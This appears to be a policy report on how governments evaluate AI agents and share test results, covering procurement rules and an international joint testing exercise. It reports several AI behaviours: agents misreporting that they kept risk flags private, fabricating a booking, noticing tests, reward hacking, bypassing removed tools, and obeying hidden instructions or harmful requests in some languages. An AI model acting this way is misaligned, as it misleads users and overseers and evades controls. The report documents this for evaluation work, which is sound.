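GSA is mainly a buyer, and it has turned to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) for help with measurement. The center is the US counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, and it already tested developers' models under separate agreements. Its agreement with GSA, announced on March 18, 2026, concerns the tests that federal buyers need.

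CAISI and GSA promised three kinds of work. CAISI would help GSA choose benchmarks and interpret the scores, and would supply testing tools. Together they would test AI hands-on in real federal workflows. According to GSA, they would also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use for their own purposes. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the guidelines would cover assessment before deployment, and that agencies would get tools to measure performance afterward, in line with their missions.

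Testing agents inside real workflows could add the most. Tests with real staff could show whether the chosen agent checks the district before it applies a rent limit, and whether caseworkers notice when it has not. A benchmark score cannot show either, though it gives the Housing Office a reason to prefer one model to another. If GSA and CAISI ran the same workflow at several agencies, they could also estimate τ, the typical difference between offices. Neither announcement mentions such a comparison, though it would fit the agreement's aim of avoiding duplicated work.

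More than eight months later, neither body appears to have published guidelines, a checklist or workflow results under the agreement. CAISSI has produced related material. In October 2026, Scale, an AI data and testing company, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, the center asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). USAi's home page now uses "SI" where it used to say "AI", and "uplift" means how much such a system adds to what people can do. As far as the announcements show, neither document is a product of the agreement with GSA, and a benefits agency would get little from a chemistry benchmark. GSA and CAISSI may have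 shared tools or advice privately, which would help USAi's users but give state governments and other countries nothing to reuse.

### NIST's tests on data that vendors have not seen

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE), which began in July 2026, shares test scores but keeps the test itself secret. This lets other buyers use the results without widely sharing the test, which vendors might train their models on.

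In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant in the program. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. The data provider learns how leading models do on its own task without running the evaluation, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with margins of uncertainty.

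Under this arrangement, the Pensions Office could submit mock claims and a definition of a correct decision. The Housing Office and the Disability Office would see every participating model's scores, but neither they nor the vendors would see the claims. The two offices therefore could not check the tasks for mistakes or for resemblance to their own work. They would need at least a good description of the types of claim and the share of the test each type makes up.

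So far, AITE offers nothing like a benefits test. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, in all of which a model receives text and an image and returns text:

| Task | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Average squared error |
| Checking images of variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
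| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost that combines missed events and false alarms |

The program started with results from a single example model. None of the tasks gives the model tools or a series of steps to carry out, so AITE does not yet test agents. NIST intends to expand the program in four phases to hundreds of tests, and eventually to accept sensitive but unclassified government data, but it has set no dates for the phases. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly for how easily it can add them, which favors tasks with one right answer over simulations such as a benefits office with a mailbox and a database.

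Participation is voluntary, so a vendor whose product does badly on such tests can opt out. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on AITE's tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks, although some generalization may become possible once there are many tasks. Even 10,000 genome trials do not remove this limit, because more trials reduce only random error.

### What US rules require agencies to share

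US agencies must do some testing whether or not they use these services. Two memoranda that OMB issued in April 2025 set the main rules. M-25-22 covers purchasing and calls for testing before the award and regular evaluation afterward. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The Housing Office's agent would be high-impact if it were a US federal system, because it can approve benefit claims.

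For such systems, M-25-21 requires testing before deployment that reflects expected conditions of use, an assessment of the system's impact and continued monitoring. An agency that cannot get access to the vendor's model or data must test in another way, either by sending requests to the system and observing the output or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The second method is cheap, but it gives the vendor data that M-25-22 advises agencies to keep hidden. Another agency about to buy from the same vendor could not then safely reuse the test.

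Both memoranda also promote sharing. M-25-21 directs agencies to share AI code they wrote or commissioned, with exceptions for reasons such as security. This might cover a test environment that an agency built for its own AI system, but not test scores, since they aren't code. M-25-22 directs GSA to set up an online repository, open only to federal agencies, for knowledge and resources about buying AI, such as standard contract clauses. GSA could put test suites and configuration records there too. GSA's plan for carrying out M-25-21, *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), lists USAi among the shared services that should help other agencies adopt AI quickly. GSA has also written a contract clause on AI, which was due to take effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

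Together, the rules require agencies to produce test evidence about the systems that matter most to the public and give them a place to share what they learn about purchasing. The rules put less emphasis on sharing the test evidence itself.

### Methods, tools and forms in other governments

The United Kingdom has concentrated on shared methods. Its cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is for public bodies that build or buy AI. It separates testing of the whole system, including its data flows and connections to other software, from evaluation of the model itself. Buyers of agents need this distinction because an agent with an excellent model can still write to the wrong tenant if its link to the address database is faulty.

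The framework explicitly covers agents. Under it, testers should examine whether an agent behaves safely on its own, copes with new situations and lets people intervene. They should also look for "reward hacking", in which a system meets its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, a housing agent told to clear its backlog might close difficult claims. To test autonomy, testers put the system in conditions it wasn't designed for and check that it hands the case to a person. Departments should test more thoroughly where mistakes would do more harm, and test again when the data or the model changes.

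UK departments may adapt all of this, since the framework is neither a checklist nor a fixed standard. That makes it easy to adopt, but two departments can follow it and produce results that can't be compared, for example if one runs ten difficult cases by hand and the other runs a thousand simulated ones. The framework invites departments to contribute what they learn, which could include worked examples and test designs, but it is not a collection of test results. There appear to be no published figures on how many departments use it or on the faults it has helped them find.

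GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, offers public bodies a testing service called Litmus, which runs safety and security tests on their AI applications. Small agencies can use it without designing their own attacks, and agencies that run the same tests get scores on the same scale. Litmus was developed around applications that answer prompts. For agents, GovTech has published a separate framework that links an agent's capabilities, such as running code or sending messages, to the risks they create and the controls that might contain them. The framework helps agencies decide what to test, but they still have to build the mock databases and mailboxes for the tests.

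Australia relies on common requirements, set out in a technical standard for government AI. The Digital Transformation Agency, the federal government's technology adviser, published the standard in 2025. It describes what agencies should do at each stage of a system's life, from design through testing and monitoring to retirement. Like the UK framework, it gives agencies common terms for describing their evidence but leaves them to produce that evidence themselves.

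US cities, counties and states have less buying power and fewer specialists. Many have joined the GovAI Coalition, started by San José in 2023, which shares templates for policies and contracts. Its AI FactSheet is a form on which vendors describe a product's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. Because every vendor answers the same questions, a city can compare bids and spot missing answers, and vendors don't have to fill in a different questionnaire for each customer. But vendors supply the answers themselves, so a vendor can report that an agent is 95% accurate without giving the city any way to check the figure or to know which scaffold and permissions the vendor used.

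The schemes therefore differ in who produces the evidence as well as in what they share.

| Scheme | What public bodies share | Who produces the evidence | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAi (US federal) | Tools, GSA's tests and model scores | GSA, and each agency for itself | Mainly models and chat |
| AITE (US, open to all) | Results, while the test data stay hidden | NIST | None so far |
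| UK framework | Methods | Each department | Explicit |
| Litmus (Singapore) | Tools and common tests | Each agency, with GovTech's service | Mainly applications that answer prompts, with separate guidance on agents |
| Technical standard (Australia) | Methods and requirements | Each agency | AI systems in general |
| GovAI Coalition FactSheet (US local) | Forms | The vendor | Any product, as the vendor describes it |

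## What have AI safety institutes learned from testing agents together?

Few of the testing schemes that governments run for their own agencies cover agents that use tools. AI safety institutes have jointly tested such agents in nine languages and have published the scores and the problems they ran into.

AI safety institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its purpose is now to build internationally recognized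 ways of measuring what advanced AI can do, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK coordinates the network in 2026.

Members held two joint exercises, in November 2024 and February 2025, before they turned to agents. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Members learned from these exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

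In July 2025, nine members published a third exercise, on agents. The United States is not listed as a participant, although CAISI had written the version of one cybersecurity benchmark that the participants used. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and names about 70 contributors.

### Data leaks and fraud

Singapore led the first half of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers took most of their tasks from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten more about fraud. Members translated the resulting 156 tasks, and 132 simulated tools, from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The testers used two models as agents but did not name them. The larger was available only through its developer, while anyone could download the smaller. Each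 agent tried each task once per language.

In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In another 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the job. The last 25 requests were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, perhaps because two recipients had the same name. A housing agent could face all three situations: a fraudulent applicant, a payslip with a hidden instruction, and two tenants with the same name.

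People who knew the language scored the runs. The larger agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%. Even the best combinations of agent and type of task mostly reached 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The models and tasks had changed, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, an agency should not assume that a model with good safety scores as a chatbot will be safe as an agent.

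These pass rates combine two kinds of failure that a buyer needs to separate. An agent failed a harmless task if it leaked a password or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a technical breakdown. For the Housing Office, a breakdown means a caseworker has to finish the claim, while a leak could expose a tenant's medical history. The French testers found a single pass rate for all the tasks extremely difficult to interpret, and the Korean testers recommended reporting refusals separately.

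### What changed with the language

Averaged over both agents, the pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly higher than in the other languages. In Telugu, though, the larger agent's pass rate was about 25 points lower than in English, and the smaller agent's was about 10 points lower. The smaller agent did better in French than in English. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance can move a pass rate by 7 or 8 points in either direction, so many of the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

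The Korean testers produced firmer evidence by comparing scores for the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 112 runs that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean. Of 127 that failed in English, only 9 passed in Korean. If language made no difference, about as many results would have changed from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The testers noticed that the agents often asked for clarification or confirmation in English but proceeded without asking in Korean. In one of the Telugu tasks, a user told the agent to pose as a phone company and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

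A good score in another language can also be misleading. The smaller agent's pass rate on the data-leak tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which scored the Farsi runs, suspected that the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. An office that tested such an agent once and then accepted an upgrade could end up with an agent less safe in Farsi than the one it tested.

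Translation errors caused some of the failures. The teams had to decide which parts of a tool to translate, and a search could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the tool. The agents caused other failures in Telugu, where the testers had written people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool, but the agents sometimes converted them back to Latin letters and found no match. The smaller agent also answered about half of the Telugu tasks in English. Technical failures made up 14% of the larger agent's data-leak runs in Telugu and 1.3% in English. A tester should correct a badly translated tool before counting the result, but mismatched names could also occur in real use, because a claims database could easily contain names in two scripts.

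These results give an office that serves the public in several languages a reason to test each language separately, and possibly to reject a product even if it does well in English. An office that works in one language can ignore most of the results.

### Automated scorers and human scorers

Two other models also scored the same runs. Averaged across languages, one disagreed with the human scorers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The model judges were more lenient than the human scorers in most languages. For example, if an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human scorers counted that as a failure, but a model judge sometimes did not.

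The Japanese team's figures for English show that the errors did not all go in the same direction:

| Type of task | Larger agent, scored by people | Larger agent, scored by a judge | Smaller agent, scored by people | Smaller agent, scored by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |

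On harmless requests that were easy to mishandle, the judge scored the smaller agent slightly higher, while people scored it 40 points lower. A buyer who relied on the judge could have chosen the wrong product, so of the problems the exercise uncovered, this one is probably the most likely to change a purchase.

Human scores were not fully consistent either. On those 25 harmless tasks in English, the smaller agent passed 28% (seven tasks) according to Japan's chapter and 12% (three tasks) according to Australia's. Some annotators set aside runs with technical failures as impossible to judge, while others marked them as passes or failures, which may explain part of the gap.

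Agreement between the judge and human reviewers was much higher in Korea and Singapore's 2026 exercise on data leaks, in which the judge answered narrow factual questions about each run. Baek and colleagues had people check a tenth of the runs. The judge's answers matched theirs on 95.6% of the questions in Korea's runs and 99.3% in Singapore's. In Singapore's sample, they matched on every question in 91.7% of runs. The tasks and models differed from those of 2025, so the improvement may not be due to the questions alone. But narrower questions take little work to write, and a buyer can check the judge by having people rescore a sample of each type of task.

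One run of the refund scenario confirms that a judge should not rely on the agent's own account. The agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the risk flags, but then listed them in a message to the customer and reported that it had kept them private.

### Agents that notice the test

Some agents wrote that they were in a simulation. In the English runs of the 2025 exercise, the testers found at least two such cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising that people use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The testers blamed unrealistic tools for many of these cases, but not all.

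Korea and Singapore built more realistic tools, and their agents mentioned the simulation in only one of the twelve scenarios, a flight booking. When the booking site would not open, one agent treated the task as a demonstration, made up a reservation and added the flights to the user's calendar.

An agent in a simulation may do harmful things that it would refuse to do in real use, or it may behave better because it recognizes a test. The testers could count only the agents that mentioned being tested. In the network's 2026 guide to automated evaluation, members warn that an agent may recognize a test without saying so, and that nobody yet has a settled way to measure how often this happens. The few cases found so far would not rule out a product, but they give the Housing Office a reason to have caseworkers check the agent's first real claims, even if it did well on mock ones.

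### Settings, tools and broken tasks

The UK led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two openly available models puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a code. The models had ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In one set of runs, they solved 68% and 57% of the Intercode puzzles but only 11% and 8% of the Cybench puzzles. Both models are now more than a year old, so the scores matter less than what the testers learned by changing one setting at a time.

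The average score became steadier over the first five attempts, and only slightly steadier over the next five. But on 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and the other model did the same on 45. A vendor's single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that its agent will succeed again.

**Length of each attempt.** Each agent could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling this limit produced almost no extra successes. One model had reached the original limit in 81% of its failures on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. Stronger agents may make better use of longer attempts, so UK AISI recommends first trying several limits on a comparable model.

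**Temperature** controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its score fell by 39%. The other model hardly changed. The detailed analysis and the published summary disagree about which model was which, but either way the advice is to find suitable settings for each model before comparing them. Korea also varied the temperature on the fraud and data-leak tasks and saw no significant effect. An agency that buys a finished product should test it at the vendor's settings, so this finding would seldom affect its choice.

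The testers removed either the tool for running Python programs or the one for typing system commands, but left the underlying software installed. The agents often found a way around this, for example by running Python from the command line, though their success rates fell somewhat and they used many more tokens. Removing a tool may therefore not be enough to restrict an agent. If the Housing Office removes the "approve payment" tool but the agent can still write to the payments database, it may still be able to approve a payment.

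The Intercode logs showed signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these can lower a good agent's score, and because the benchmark is public, every institute that uses it gets the same faults. Before an agency rejects a bidder over a low score, it should check that someone can complete the failed tasks.

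### What Inspect makes the same, and what it leaves open

The cybersecurity tests ran on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for AI testing. Inspect provides ready-made code for sending tasks to a model, connecting tools, handling errors and keeping logs. Testers can keep the parts of a test in separate modules, so a second institute can test a different model without changing the tasks or scoring. UK AISI also suggested code that translates each provider's format into Inspect's own terms, such as messages and tool calls. Canada, Kenya and Korea ran none of the cybersecurity tests but helped analyze the results.

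For the fraud and data-leak tasks, Singapore ran the main tests itself on similar software, called Moonshot, and sent the results to the other members for scoring. This simpler approach kept the set-up the same for every language without requiring each member to rebuild it.

Testers who share software still have many choices to make. The two cybersecurity models ran at the same temperature but differed in other settings that limit which words a model can choose. The testers think these other settings explain why only one model did worse at high temperatures. Testers also choose the judge, the simulated user, the point at which an attempt ends and the company that hosts the model.

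Korea and Singapore's exercise shows how much such choices can matter. Korea built its set-up on Inspect, while Singapore wrote its own. On the six scenarios Korea designed, one agent met 94% of the criteria for doing the job correctly in Singapore's set-up and another met 86%. In Korea's set-up, the first agent met 85% and the second met 90%. A buyer who cared most about correct work would have chosen a different agent depending on the set-up. On safe handling of data, the same agent came first in both.

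To stop endless runs, Singapore set a limit of 60 steps, while Korea used Inspect's message limit, set at 150. A step can contain several messages, so the limits are not equivalent. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore cut off 17 of 180 runs and left them out of its scores, while Korea cut off none. Leaving out unfinished runs can inflate the score of an agent that gets stuck. Agencies that share an Inspect test therefore need to agree on limits and how to count unfinished runs, as well as on the code.

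The institutes ran the models in their own scaffolds, which a buyer would have to replace with the vendor's. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says evaluators should access a system the way its users do and reproduce its tools and safeguards. The Housing Office would therefore have to connect the shared test to its own configured agent, not just select the same model in Inspect.

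### How far buyers can follow the exercise

The 2025 exercise is a good example of how to organize shared tests, but it provides poor evidence about products. The institutes wanted to improve their methods, so they withheld the models' names and used a simple scaffold with few safeguards. As a result, a buyer cannot look up a product in the results, and a vendor's finished agent might do better or worse than the agents tested. Most of the tasks were public, so later models may also have been trained on them.

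The institutes' division of labor would suit agencies well. One agency can run the tests while others contribute tasks from their own work and score the results in languages they know. For instance, the Pensions Office could run a common set of mock claims for all three benefits offices, and the Housing Office could write and score the ones about rent. The agencies would have to budget for preparation, since the institutes still had to check a great deal by hand even when they used machine translation.

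The network's later guidance covers only part of what these offices need. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that members agreed evaluations should have a clear purpose, be repeatable by others, and take different languages and cultures into account. Members also agreed that evaluators should test whole systems, but not on how. Their guide to automated evaluation, completed in July, does not cover tests of agents. Members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

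Individual institutes have offered advice that buyers can use now. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators first list the failures they would not accept however high the overall score, and retest until those are gone. They can judge everything else by comparing the system with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same work. The Housing Office might refuse any agent that reveals a fraud flag, but accept one that misreads payslips no more often than its caseworkers do.

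*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's institute and published by the country's innovation and industry department (ISED), recommends reporting the tested configuration and a margin of error with almost every score. If an agent passes 83 of 100 tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that passes 87 may be no better. Even with such reporting, Singapore AISI considers results for whole systems difficult to compare across deployments, and lists shared reporting standards among the work still to do.

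## Do government tests of frontier models reach the agencies that buy them?

Governments test frontier models, the most capable AI models, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to develop weapons, often before the models go on sale. The results could be valuable to purchasing agencies, few of which could safely test for themselves whether an agent can break into a computer network. But the results go mainly to the developer and national security officials, and there seems to be no regular process for sharing them with the staff who buy agents for, say, a benefits office.

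### What developers give the testers

Developers submit their models voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, also typically tests models before their public release (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The two institutes chose to publish their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the American agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers.

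In May 2026, CAISI, the successor to the US institute, signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do without those restrictions. The Housing Office would buy the version with safeguards, so for that office the results describe something close to the worst case. They don't show how often the agent misreads a payslip.

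The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through a task force called TRAINS. Its first members came from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The task force has since grown, but it still focuses on national security. Even in a member department, the expert who learns that a model is good at hacking may never meet the people who buy the department's software.

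Public reports were the only way every buyer could get the test results. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd cites reports in which CAISI found significant security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He argues that such reports help businesses avoid unsafe products. A benefits agency choosing a model could have used them in the same way.

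### What Executive Order 14409 changed

In early May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test the safety of AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The plan would have served government buyers directly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, contains no such requirement and is mainly about cybersecurity.

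The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. These agencies also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but that clause does not mention agencies that buy AI.

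The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. This period comes before release to "other trusted partners", organizations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Developers and the government choose these partners together. Some news reports instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models.

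Some public bodies may still get a covered model early. The order tells officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". An agency could therefore receive a model because that model did well on the classified benchmarks, without seeing the results.

CAISI's public reports on models stopped a week after the order. Amrith Ramkumar broke the story in the Wall Street Journal on June 9, in "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause the reports while the government carried out the order. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing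 models and working with other agencies.

Budd wrote to Cairncross on June 26 to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". Members of Congress asked more questions in August, but by November the center had still not resumed its reports, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It still publishes work on methods, such as its November draft guidance on measuring uplift. An agency can therefore learn from the center how to run a test, but not how the models on its shortlist performed.

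One security decision did reach customers that June. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. This timing comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit against the government. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, after letting selected partners use Mythos 5 again.

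If the Housing Office's agent had run on Fable 5, it could have stopped working that afternoon. The office would have needed to know whether the government feared misuse by hackers or had found that the model made dangerous mistakes. Either way, caseworkers could have taken over the pending claims, but if the model made such mistakes, they might also have had to recheck claims the agent had already approved.

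### A framework that only participants have seen

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It does not plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments do not know whether any of them can become a trusted partner.

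People briefed on the framework leaked some of its contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It defines a covered model as one that is closed (not released for others to download), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part. The administration also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release.

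That last point would help buyers, because a result for a nearly finished model is more likely to hold for the product on sale. The exclusion of open models hurts agencies that may want to run one on their own computers to keep claimants' records in-house. CAISI's published reports covered open models from DeepSeek, so the pause in reporting and the framework's limits leave those agencies with less official evidence than they had in May.

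Many vendors know no more about the framework than their customers do. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. A company that sells a benefits agent often builds it on another developer's model. If that developer doesn't share the government's assessment, the vendor can't pass it on, even if the Housing Office asks.

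Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for access to models. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group sought a court order by September 30, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled. Even if the group won everything it asked for, buyers would get the rules of the review but not the results for any model. They could still learn from the rules whether the government tests agents with tools or only models, and whether it tests again after an update.

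### When British testers had to wait

Test results can also fail to reach other countries. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly cites Politico, which first reported the request on September 24. A senior US official told Politico that the developers are American companies and that the government applies this policy to every new frontier model. The two companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

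In its account of the Politico report, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant says that neither company objected and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly counts the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. What OpenAI did in practice is less clear. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication.

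The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The policy could change again. In November, intelligence chief Jay Clayton became interim head of the office that made the request, and the nominee for the permanent post is awaiting Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

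A delay of a few weeks matters less to most buyers than to a security institute. A British benefits office would seldom install a model on the day of its release, and UK AISI can test the public version afterward. The institute does lose time to warn the developer, and perhaps access to a version without safeguards. Dependence is the more serious problem, because a purchasing rule that required a British pre-release test would let a decision in Washington delay a British purchase. Such a rule would need to allow an alternative, such as a test after release.

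### Who controls the US center

An agency that can't see how testers reached a result has to trust the testers. CAISI had three leaders in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says his removal was attributed partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

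The center was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

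Critics of this arrangement fear that political officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though ABC News gives no example of a changed finding. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. For a buyer, the risk is greatest when a result is favorable and secret. Outsiders can repeat at least some of the tests in a published report, but a buyer told only that a model passed must rely on the independence of the people who said so.

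### The arguments about secrecy

There are strong reasons to keep parts of these tests secret. A detailed cyber benchmark can contain methods that attackers would find useful, and a ranking of models by hacking skill could help criminals choose one. According to the Journal's sources, officials had misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind when they paused CAISI's reports. Secrecy also keeps developers from training models on the questions. Since participation is voluntary, developers might stop handing over unreleased models if the details leaked. The Congressional Research Service points out that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems could become a target.

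These reasons apply to test questions, working attacks and unreleased products, but they are much weaker for the framework's procedures, which the White House describes as unclassified. People can accept the security case and still favor publication, as Senator Budd does. He supports the NSA's role in testing and wants CAISI to work with it, but he also argues that open findings help other researchers test models.

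Critics also doubt that the agencies running the classified process will catch their own mistakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that CISA, one of the three agencies, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to notice an error.

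The federation proposes adding an independent assessor. For this role, the Department of Defense would appoint government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

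This plan would keep the benchmarks classified while giving someone outside the NSA a chance to find a faulty test. It would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, although the federation considers the burden manageable. It would be less effective against political pressure, because the research centers depend on the government for their contracts. A second assessment also would not help the Housing Office unless someone wrote an unclassified summary of it.

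### One test for several governments

In February 2025, Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem chemistry benchmark, became the first outside company authorized to test models on behalf of the US AI Safety Institute. This offered another way to share results, since a developer could have Scale test a model once and then, if it wished, send the results to AI safety institutes around the world. Scale and the US institute would write the criteria together, starting with areas such as mathematics, reasoning and programming. Scale said the arrangement would open testing to developers of all sizes and save governments the cost of building their own facilities.

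This design would avoid repeated tests, but it lets the developer choose which results to share, so an institute may see only the good ones. The arrangement also doesn't extend to purchasing agencies. A purchasing agency could avoid both problems by asking every bidder to include its complete Scale results, including failures, in its bid. The agency would still have to run its own tests on benefits work.

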